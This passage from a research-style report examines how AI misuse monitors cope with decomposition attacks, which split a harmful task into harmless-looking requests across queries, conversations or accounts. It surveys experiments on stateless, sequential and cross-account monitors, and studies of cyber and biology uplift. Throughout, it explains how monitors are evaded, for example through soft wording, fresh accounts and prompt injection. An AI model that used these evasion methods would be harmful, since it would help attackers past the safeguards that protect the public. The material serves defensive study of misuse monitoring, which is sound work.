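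Decomposition can defeat the calculation without a jailbreak. If each piece looks just like an honest request, the monitor flags it at the same 0.1% rate as honest requests. Over 100 queries, it flags 9.5% of attackers and the same share of honest users. The argument therefore depends on the gap between the 5% flag rate for attack queries and the 0.1% rate for honest ones at least as much as on the number of queries. Sun and colleagues compared how often monitors blocked attack requests and matched benign ones, and found that the ratio was usually close to one. Redwood Research's example needs a ratio of 50.

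#### Attacks that need only a few answers

If the monitor has a 5% chance of recognising any given query, it catches 79% of attackers who need 30 queries, 40% of those who need ten and 5% of those who need one. To catch 99.4% of attackers who need five, it would have to recognise about 64% of their queries.

Redwood Research considers whether between one and 30 very good answers could be dangerous, for example by supplying a key idea or pointing to the right source. It doubts that so few answers would help much with bioterrorism, but says the question may be a crux. This question also affects the choice between monitoring methods. If most of the uplift comes from one bottleneck step, the monitor no longer has a hundred chances to catch the attacker, only the few queries about that step, and it has to recognise those reliably.

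For hacking, by contrast, Redwood Research saw the main danger as cheaper labour for the thousands of people who already hack for pay. On that view, a company might allow up to 100,000 criminal queries and still keep the damage below $100 million. That estimate may be out of date. Brown and colleagues note in a 2026 paper that models can now find thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and a single one could be worth more to an attacker than weeks of routine help.

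#### Many attackers, or many accounts

If each attacker has a 0.6% chance of escape, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 200 independent attackers gets through. Redwood Research replies that the company would notice a wave of that size. The company could adopt a rule to close the service or make the monitoring much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations are open. This works if the monitor catches some of the attackers, but not if they all share a method it cannot detect, because there would then be no investigations to count.

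Spreading the queries over several accounts weakens the argument more. The 99.4% figure is calculated as if the campaign ends at the first confirmed query, which is reasonable if the company has the user's passport and the police act on the report. If the attacker can simply open another account, each flag only deprives them of one account and one answer. At 5% per query, an attacker who collects 100 answers is banned about five times on average, but still gets all 100 answers even though the monitor works as designed.

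### Why the record of requests cannot settle the question

A company can fail to connect those accounts from their requests. Sun and colleagues show why with two imagined worlds, one with a single person behind three accounts and one with three strangers.

Sun and colleagues' proof compares one monitor's decisions in both worlds, using the same random numbers for any random choices it makes. The first request is identical in both, so the monitor makes the same decision. Each later request then arrives with an identical history, so the later decisions match too. The record of requests and decisions is therefore the same whether or not an attack succeeded. They call this *non-identification*, which means that the same data fit two different states of the world.

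The result holds only if no account obtains enough to complete the task on its own, the rest of the traffic does not supply the missing pieces, and the monitor sometimes lets the whole set through. A monitor that refuses every request prevents the attack in both worlds, but it still cannot distinguish between them.

A company that would settle for a good guess about whether a user is an attacker can apply Bayes' theorem. The odds after seeing a piece of evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more often attackers produce that evidence than honest users do. A flag from Redwood Research's monitor multiplies the odds by 50, since it appears on 5% of attack queries and 0.1% of honest ones. A record that attackers and honest users are equally likely to produce multiplies the odds by one, so studying it leaves the company with the base rate.

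The company also cannot learn from experience which requests it was right to block, because the record doesn't show whether a blocked request came from an attacker or a harmless user. The attacker does learn whether each request got through.

Real campaigns may not look like collections of strangers. Attackers may write in similar ways, work at the same hours or connect through the same network, and a monitor can use all these clues. Brown and colleagues' monitor groups similar requests for this reason. In simulated traffic it caught more campaigns than a stateless monitor did, although its advantage narrowed when benign traffic grew from ten to 100 times the attack traffic. That ratio is still far below the million to one of the invented service. Non-identification rules out a guarantee against an attacker who leaves no such clues, but field data would be needed to show how many attackers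 are that careful.

### What linkage is worth

Linkage can help even when it reveals nothing about the attacker, as long as it identifies honest users. Sun and colleagues' rule to refuse newcomers at a guarded step works this way, and a company can turn it on for only some campaigns.

Let d be the share of matched benign requests that the rule refuses when it is always on, and let λ be the share of campaigns during which the rule is switched on. Then, against an attacker who arrives as a newcomer and tries each step once,

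share of matched requests refused = λ × d

attack success rate = 1 − λ

Full protection means λ = 1, so the loss is d. In the set of 91 tasks, d is the 0.80% already mentioned if the company recognises its regular users, and the full 17.54% if every honest user also looks like a newcomer.

Suppose the company will refuse at most 1% of matched requests. If it can recognise users, it can keep the rule on all the time and stop every attack. If every user looks new, it can switch the rule on in only 5.7% of campaigns, and 94.3% of attacks succeed.

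Partial recognition falls between these results, rather close to the worse end. Sun and colleagues tried 800 random ways of sorting the honest requests into recognisable groups. With refusals still limited to 1%, the median attack success rate was 80%, and nine out of ten groupings gave a rate between 36% and 91%. A company that recognises only some of its regular users should not expect most of the benefit of recognising all of them.

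Even in the favourable case, where users are fully recognisable and the limit is the same 1%, the attack success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

To link requests scattered across accounts, the company needs evidence from outside the request records. Reliable identity checks can connect accounts belonging to the same person. Charging for accounts makes each new one expensive, and authorisation restricts a capability to people who have shown that they may use it. Sun and colleagues list all three among the possible remedies and note that they also make access harder for honest users.

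Imperfect identity checks can still help, because making new accounts slow to obtain may be enough. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring that delay directly. During the main test, the company doesn't ban red-team members but adds time to their score whenever it would have banned them. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the checks.

By Redwood Research's numbers, an attacker who needs 100 answers is banned about five times. If a replacement account takes a week to obtain, the bans add roughly five weeks to the campaign. An attacker who needs only five answers is banned about once every four campaigns, which adds less than two days per campaign on average.

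## How researchers find the hard steps of an attack

To find the hard steps of a cyberattack, researchers can study thousands of past incidents and have AI models attack test networks. Biological attacks are too rare for that, so researchers rely on expert judgement and on laboratory experiments that imitate parts of an attacker's work.

### Costing past cyberattacks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2025, identifies the stages of a cyberattack that take the most resources, then tests whether an AI model could reduce the resources an attacker needs for them.

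To choose which attacks to study, the researchers first analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued, along with databases of major incidents. They picked seven types of attack that are common, do serious damage and could benefit from AI. These include phishing, malware, attacks that flood a website with traffic, and attacks that use software flaws nobody else has discovered.

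The 12,000 attempts show where attackers asked for help, but they may not have needed it, since someone may well ask a chatbot about something they could look up in five minutes. To find the hard steps, the researchers used detailed timelines of real break-ins from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to list likely bottlenecks for each type of attack.

They then checked the list with ten of Google's offensive security experts, using 13 famous attacks from 2010 onwards. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and money that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. A second expert looked at each attack. The researchers priced the working days at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

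| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control (directing the captured machines) | 3 | 6.4% |
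| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The 10% threshold is low. If all seven stages of an attack cost the same, each would account for about 14% of the total, and all seven would count as bottlenecks. The averages are also sensitive to outliers. The last stage of an attack cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds break-in of 2020.

The larger problem for a monitor is that a time-consuming stage doesn't necessarily stop people. The survey assumed a professional who could finish every stage given enough days. It also identified broad stages rather than individual steps, and one of them, "preparing the malicious software," includes much of ordinary programming. A company could use the table to decide where to look for bottleneck knowledge but would still have to work out which requests to guard.

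Finally, the researchers tested a model on the skills that the bottlenecks require. They used 50 hacking challenges that their supplier had never published, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of them, including four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection, but only about 6% of those about exploiting flaws. It often mistyped commands or repeated the same steps. The researchers concluded that, at that point, AI mostly gave attackers speed and scale.

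That score is now out of date. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on a benchmark motivated by the same framework, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). These may not be the same challenges as before, so the scores are only loosely comparable. Google had also added 13 more difficult challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish.

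### When a model carries out the whole attack

Testing each step of an attack separately can miss the difficulty of combining them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a test built around complete attack scenarios, starts from the observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. If combining the steps is the hard part, a stateless monitor has little to look for, because no single request shows how the steps are combined.

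The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to measure this. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

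A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished the 32 steps in six of ten attempts and solved a second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an earlier round in which it finished two of ten, but with so few attempts the difference means little.

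Both networks were easy targets because no staff defended them, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the models started with network access. AISI had also built the 32-step network with a route for the model to find.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, and that the newer model's successful runs had a median cost of $168.

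A setup error helped the models by giving them more initial access than AISI intended, though it gave them no passwords. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and again nobody was defending the network. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

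Even so, relying on a list of routes is risky. AISI designed the whole Zero Energy network, and the models still found routes through it that AISI had not put there. A company listing the routes to a real attack knows far less about the targets than AISI knew about its own simulation, so its list will probably have gaps.

Despite these results, the hard steps are still worth guarding. Guarding them matters more once a model can complete them, because the model then gives an attacker more uplift.

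Models that carry out whole attacks may make some attackers easier to catch. If one agent does all 32 steps through one service, the guarded step reaches the monitor along with the rest. An attacker who uses decomposition to hide that step has to join the pieces elsewhere, either by hand or with a weaker model, and weaker models were bad at joining them.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, the best evidence comes from people rather than simulations. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to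 choose.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models, which ran without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial had nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. If language models had doubled the odds of success, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with language models (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range includes both a reduction and a large increase, though some benefit is more likely than none.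 The factor does not multiply from task to task. The same statistical model estimated it at 1.32 for the three core tasks together.

Language models seem to have helped people start the tasks more than finish them. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The estimate also gives a rough idea of how many successes a perfect guard could have prevented. If language models multiply successes by 1.42, 100 of every 142 successes would have happened without them. Blocking all the models' help would have prevented the other 42, or about 30%. That share rises to 62% at the top of the interval and falls to zero at the bottom.

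#### Knowledge or hands-on skill?

If the novices had mainly lacked information, the language models should have made a large difference. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting. Yet both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone work teaches technique better than reading about it. A monitor can only withhold what the model would have supplied. If the model can't teach hands-on skill, the monitor has nothing to withhold, and the need for that skill protects the public without any monitoring.

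But hands-on skill cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers had expected novices to struggle with one task that depended heavily on technique people usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet-only group and 69% of the group with language models completed it. Novices had far more trouble with a task that also required design work. The language models often gave wrong answers on that task, and the participants may not have known enough to notice. People with language models ordered their first materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to choose the right ones.

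How long the result will hold depends partly on whether it came from wrong answers or from inexperience with hands-on work. A better model won't improve anyone's manual skill, but it may well make fewer design errors and give beginners clearer explanations. The participants used the models of June to August 2025, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, especially with extra software tools attached. A trial with current models would be needed to show how much wrong answers and inexperience each contributed to the 2025 result.

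The trial also left out barriers that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one continuous project.

### What incidents, experts and trials can each show

Incident records describe real attackers, but they miss most of the failed attempts that would reveal bottlenecks, because someone who gives up at a hard step rarely leaves anything to investigate. Mandiant's timelines come largely from attacks that got far enough to need cleaning up. They can help a defender estimate coverage by showing which steps successful attackers took, but they contain little evidence of which steps stopped everyone else.

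Experts can consider attacks that nobody has tried yet, but their predictions about AI have been poor, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Before the laboratory trial, a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the predicted advantage for language models did not appear. AISI, by contrast, underestimated models on Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test. A model solved it the first time AISI used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

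Of these methods, only a randomised trial measures uplift directly, because it compares similar people with and without the model. But trials are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and their 153 participants were still too few for a clear result. Trials also cannot use real weapons, and the participants are volunteers rather than attackers. Tests on AISI's simulated networks are quicker, but they measure what a model can do alone, not how much it helps a person.

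A company choosing a step to guard could reasonably draw up candidates from past incidents and expert opinion, and run trials only in the few cases where guarding a step would block many honest users. Treating an expert's list as settled would be unwise when nobody has tested any of it.

### Novices and experts get stuck in different places

One objection to guarding bottlenecks is that a step that stops a novice may not slow an expert. DeepMind's survey assumed a professional and the laboratory trial recruited beginners, so neither of these two main studies could have found the other group's bottlenecks.

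The same model can also help trained and less trained users by very different amounts. Google reports that outside testers who tried Gemini 3 Pro on chemical and biological scenarios found that it might save time for technically trained users, but was of minimal use to people with less training and sometimes made things worse for them. In hacking, beginners may be starting to benefit more. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with human hackers and reached the conclusion in their title, though they add that realistic tests now need active defenders.

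A guard that only stops novices can be worth having, depending on how many novices there are and how much the model helps them. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack, and ten experts each have a 10% chance. Without AI, each group would succeed once on average. Now suppose a model triples the novices' chances by getting them through one hard step, and raises the experts' chances to 15% by saving them time. It adds two successes among novices and half a success among experts, so a guard on the novices' step prevents 80% of the added harm. With only 100 novices, it would prevent less than 30%.

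The reply is weaker for experts. If the model mainly saves them time, that benefit is spread over many ordinary requests, and no single step is worth guarding. Brown and colleagues' monitors, which analyze many requests together, are better suited to that kind of misuse. Identity checks are also better suited to it, if the expert has no legitimate credentials.

### When a bottleneck moves before the monitor does

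A more serious objection is that AI progress can move the bottlenecks faster than designers update the monitor. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat both trends. If the length doubles every 4.7 months and designers review the monitor once a year, models at each review would be able to handle tasks almost six times as long as at the previous one.

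A list of guarded steps can become outdated in two ways as models improve. A model may learn to complete a step it previously couldn't help with, so an unguarded step now needs a guard. Or a model without safeguards may catch up, so help with a guarded step is no longer scarce. AISI estimates that open models, which people can run on their own computers without a monitor, are four to eight months behind leading closed models. Attackers may therefore be able to get similar help elsewhere less than a year after a closed model gains a dangerous skill.

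Defenders can partly address the first problem by testing often and measuring partial progress. Testing only at major releases is not enough, because the newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the earlier one's success rate without a change of name. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting completed attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged half of the 32 steps before any model had finished them all. Google sets an "alert threshold" below the capability level it considers dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold but did not reach the dangerous level, and Google kept its cyber safeguards on the model.

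Testers will not always get an early warning. On Zero Energy, one OpenAI model failed every time and a later one succeeded every time, so there was no gradual rise in the success rate for testers to notice. A cautious company would have to guard a necessary step of an attack before its model can help much with that step.

The second problem is harder because no company controls what others release. Barriers outside the model should last longer, because a chatbot cannot supply physical materials, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders no matter how capable models become.

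## Experiments with monitors that piece a campaign together

Intent reconstruction needs no list of hard steps, so it should not go out of date when a bottleneck changes. But the monitor must be able to distinguish an attack from honest work once it sees the pieces together. Researchers have tested such monitors on single conversations, on one user's history and on traffic from many accounts. The results depend heavily on the honest traffic in each test, because an attack is easy to spot if no honest user asks for anything similar.

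### One conversation

An attacker who makes every request in one conversation is the easiest to catch, because the company already knows the requests belong together. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, an ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference paper, tests this case with DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks. The tasks include answering questions, generating images and carrying out jobs as an agent, and each has a version split into harmless-looking requests. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average.

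The paper's defence is a *sequential monitor*. Each time a request arrives, a small language model reads all the requests so far and judges whether together they serve a harmful goal. With a carefully written prompt, this monitor stopped 93% of attacks, and the paper calls guarding against them "surprisingly easy". The monitor did better than OpenAI's o3-mini and Llama Guard 4, Meta's ready-made safety classifier, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when attackers mixed in many unrelated tasks.

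The usefulness of a 93% detection rate depends on how many honest conversations the monitor also stops. Pramod and colleagues reran several of the paper's prompts on DecomposedHarm's 582 harmful and 583 benign agent tasks, allowing false positives on at most 10% of the benign ones. The simplest prompt caught 94% of the harmful conversations, and a version that asked for step-by-step reasoning caught 95%. They used a different model as the monitor, so this is not an exact replication, but it suggests that the high detection rate is achievable if a company can tolerate stopping up to one in ten honest conversations.

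The benign conversations in this test are ordinary multi-step jobs. Many begin much like a harmful one, which makes the test harder than a comparison with random chat. But the test does not include matched benign requests, such as one from a consultant hired by a company to send its staff fake phishing emails.

Monitoring with memory also takes more computation. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every message reads the equivalent of 465 messages in a conversation of 30 equally long ones, while a stateless monitor reads 30. Small models keep this manageable. Pramod and colleagues measured their monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random benign one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their sequential monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even on a model with two billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

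### Alarms that come too early

Pramod and colleagues also counted the alarms that came in the useful interval between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. In one of their conversations, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and passes stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 is too late to protect the data, and one at message 1 is too early because the user has only asked for a web search. An alarm at message 14 is also too early by this definition, because the email is still an unsent draft and has harmed nobody.

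The table shows results for five monitors, all running on the same model and limited to false positives on 10% of benign conversations.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | Flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for harmful intent | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in light of the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
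| Quotations that another model picked out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |
| Requests and tool results, with the simplest DecomposedHarm prompt | 94% | 14% |

The timing figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test data. When they set the thresholds using separate conversations, the share of well-timed alarms fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

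Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, though a monitor that waits for evidence might be expected to raise them too late. The researchers read 21 of them and found that they were often about preparatory steps. In one case, nothing harmful had happened. Part of the problem is how timing is defined. The monitor that looks for harmful intent often flags the user's request one message before the agent agrees to it, and after adjusting for this, it does about as well as the monitor that judges actions.

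How much an early alarm matters depends on what the company does with it. If the company only withholds an answer, an early alarm stops the attack sooner. But if it bans the user, it may be acting on a web search and an unsent draft, which an honest user could also have produced.

The stateless monitor in the first row, which looks at one agent message at a time, caught 78% of the split attacks. Adding memory raised this to about 95%. An agent working through a split task often does something plainly harmful, such as breaking into an account, well before it reaches the final goal. This suggests that many split attacks still contain a step that a monitor can recognise on its own, which is encouraging for bottleneck monitoring. This result may not carry over to attackers who only ask questions and do the work themselves. The model that wrote these conversations had seen the overall goal, which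 could have made the agent's behaviour more blatant, although two checks found no sign that the tested monitor relied on this.

#### Reacting to words or to actions

Pramod and colleagues tested whether the monitors react to harm or to harmful-sounding language by copying the harmful conversations and changing the copies so that the agent refuses to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judge actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the copies on most models. The researchers count these flags as false positives because nobody came to harm. A company looking for attackers might reasonably disagree, since a person whose harmful request was refused may try again elsewhere.

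Their benchmark also covers *prompt injection*, in which someone hides an instruction in an email or web page to hijack another person's agent. Here the benign conversations contain the same malicious text as the harmful ones, but the agent ignores it. The monitor that judged the whole conversation for harmful intent had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the one that judged the agent's latest action scored 0.985. The intent monitor had scored 0.96 on the split attacks, but honest users there did not send suspicious text. That score may therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat honest experts whose requests read like an attacker's.

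### One user over many sessions

An attacker can also spread requests over separate conversations on one account. Brown and colleagues (2025) built a test for this case called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses.

They needed tasks for which an attacker would actually need a guarded model, and existing tests had few. Weak models without safeguards could already do many of the supposedly harmful tasks. In WMDP, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions without refusing, so there was no safeguard for an attacker to get past. Brown and colleagues therefore made harder and more harmful questions, and filtered them:

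1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more harmful, which gave 4,800 candidates.
2. Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042.
3. A Claude model with safety training had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
4. Weak models without safeguards had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 questions about biology.

The researchers added 15 questions about cybersecurity. The last filter removes anything an attacker could get from a weak model, so it works like the scarcity test for bottleneck knowledge. Splitting the questions often got around the refusals. GPT-5 correctly answered about 1% of the biology questions when asked directly, and about half when the attacker split them up.

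The benchmark also shows how quickly bottleneck knowledge can stop being scarce. Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger open models as the attacker's own. One of them answered 73% of the biology questions correctly by itself, and help from GPT-5 did not raise its score. Even a perfect monitor on GPT-5 would not have lowered that attacker's score on these questions. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because there were only 50 questions and agreement between models was the standard for a right answer.

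#### What a user's history adds

Single requests gave the monitors little evidence. Llama Guard 3, an earlier Meta classifier, separated pieces of the refused questions from pieces of ordinary WMDP questions with an AUC of only 0.60. Training it on examples of this attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

Brown and colleagues then tested their monitor that reads a user's past requests together. It stores up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, regardless of age. Storing the 30 most recent requests instead worked badly when harmful requests made up a small share of the user's traffic.

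The gain from this memory depended on the model. With the specially trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Reconstructing intent takes some reasoning, so better models may well improve this method further.

Despite an AUC of 0.86, between 81% and 88% of the monitor's alarms were false when the threshold was set to catch at least 90% of attackers. The paper's table labels this share a false positive rate, but every entry equals one minus the precision (the share of alarms that are right), so it does not show what share of honest users the monitor would block. The entries for very rare harmful requests are also hard to interpret. In one setting, one request in 4,000 is harmful, while the paper describes histories of 10 to 400 requests. If those lengths apply here, most of the "attackers" in that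 setting sent nothing harmful, and the 17% precision probably reflects how many attackers were in the sample rather than the monitor's ability to find them.

The benign requests came from WMDP questions split up in the same way, so they share the subject and format of the attacker's requests and are harder to distinguish from them than everyday chat would be. But the researchers labelled each request as benign or harmful according to the question it came from, and no real biologist or security professional sent any of them. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the monitor would block a virologist who needs the same answer as an attacker.

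This design also depends on the scores for single requests, because a request that looks innocent may never enter the memory. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests that this is a serious weakness. The study used 647 harmful requests, each written in blunter and softer wording with the same intent. At a false positive rate of 1%, monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the model refused as one it answered. Of the 344 requests that the model answered only in a soft wording, each monitor missed between 153 and 321. The pieces of a split attack are softly worded by design, so a memory that keeps only the most suspicious requests could easily leave them out.

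Attackers can defeat this memory by changing accounts, but Brown and colleagues argue that doing so takes time and money and may itself look unusual. They point to a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved, even though the attackers had split the work into plausible requests.

### Many accounts

Brown and colleagues (2026) built an attack that splits a hacking task across several accounts so that no single account reveals the goal. A weak model that could solve none of ten hard security challenges on its own solved about 37% of them by giving disguised pieces of the work to a stronger model.

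A standard stateless monitor caught the distributed attacks only about 20% of the time at modest false positive rates, but it caught almost every attack whose pieces all appeared in one conversation. The distributed attacks could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor detected them. On average, it caught the single-conversation attacks while the attacker was still gaining access, whereas a distributed attack could carry out essentially the whole exploit.

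#### How the monitor joins the pieces

The stateful monitor groups similar requests from all accounts and passes suspicious cases to a second language model. To find the right group for a new request, it compares the request with the centre of every existing group. When a request joins a group, that group's centre shifts slightly. A group's combined score can trigger a review only if several of its stored conversations each exceed a minimum score. The second model then sees the most suspicious conversations from several related groups.

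Comparing a request with group centres is much quicker than comparing it with every earlier conversation, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay. The second model is instructed to treat a pattern across different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions software flaws or how to fix them.

Suppose the limit is 1.5 for the sum of the three highest scores in a group, and each must be at least 0.4. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. A standard monitor with a refusal threshold of 0.8 would allow all three. The scores add up to 1.6, so the second model reviews the third request with the other two shown alongside it.

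#### What joining the accounts gained

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attack tasks in ten or 100 times as much benign traffic, and drew new benign traffic five times. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Benign traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
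| 10 times | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85% | 9.0% |

The standard monitor does far better here than in the earlier test, where it scored 20%, likely because a campaign gives it many chances and one refusal is enough to count. Joining accounts therefore adds about 6 to 12 percentage points with light benign traffic and 11 points with heavy traffic. At the higher catch rate, joining accounts also roughly halves the number of honest conversations that the monitor interrupts.

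With 100 times as much benign traffic, the attacker took 25.4 harmful steps before detection by the stateful monitor and 37.2 before detection by the standard one, on the paper's timing measure. The stateful monitor caught 85% of campaigns and the standard one 68%. The timing measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than from detecting each one sooner.

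The amount of benign traffic also limits precision. One example in the paper mixes 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 benign ones. At a false positive rate of 4.3%, the monitor would interrupt about 1,170 benign conversations, so even if it refused all 272 harmful ones, fewer than one in five of its refusals would be correct. At a rate of 1.5%, precision would be at most about 40%, or roughly 80% with only ten times as much benign traffic as harmful. On a real service, where attacks are far rarer, precision would be much lower at the same error rates. Low precision may be acceptable for refusals or short delays, but not for automatic bans.

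The benign traffic came from coding agents and from chats about using websites. The monitor's policy forbids hacking challenges but allows ordinary programming and defensive security work, so a student practising on the same challenges would count as an attacker. Brown and colleagues say they chose this policy for the experiment and do not claim that companies should refuse such challenges. The second model's instructions also include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work. The false positive rate therefore mainly measures how often the monitor flags ordinary computer work as hacking, and gives little information about how it would treat a professional tester.

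#### Attackers who repeat themselves

Over two months, six people who could see the monitor's scores and groups made more than 100,000 attempts to defeat successive versions of it. These attempts showed that related requests could end up in separate groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in a group's memory and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which attackers tried to deceive the second model with false evidence.

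The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. People who look for a jailbreak tend to try variations of the same idea from one account after another, and the monitor analyzes these variations together. As related activity built up across sessions, the monitor flagged more requests, but additional text within a conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand words.

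So the method works best against attackers who repeat themselves. Brown and colleagues conclude that it "helps to catch but does not solve" distributed misuse, and that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still complete part of a task. Someone who needs only two or three answers and gets them at the first attempt leaves little for the monitor to group. A bottleneck monitor has a better chance of catching that person if one of the answers is recognisable by itself.

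#### Honest groups and unreliable labels

Honest people also send related requests from many accounts. Khilar notes that a homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts can send near-identical prompts from several accounts. In his analysis of campaigns to copy a model, even one such close-knit group a week made detection abruptly harder.

Khilar's other results are more favorable to defenders. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, one honest user in 400 does work similar to the campaign's, and the monitor can tell what kind of work each account does. Then only about 14 campaign accounts could stay hidden for twelve weeks. This number grows with the square root of the number of accounts, so about 140 could stay hidden on a service 100 times as large. The limit is a real obstacle to copying a model, which takes a great many queries, but it would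 hardly affect an attacker who needs three answers from three accounts.

A company might not know how well its monitor works. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) trained a detector on synthetic user sessions that included coordinated campaigns across accounts, and measured its performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels but 0.313 against the labels a company's safety team would realistically have, because those labels were less accurate than the detector. The synthetic data probably partly explains the near-perfect score, but the gap would be a problem for any company that judged or retrained its monitor using its own records. The company might discard a good monitor, or train a new one to find only the kinds of misuse its staff already recognise.

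## Experiments with monitors that track capabilities

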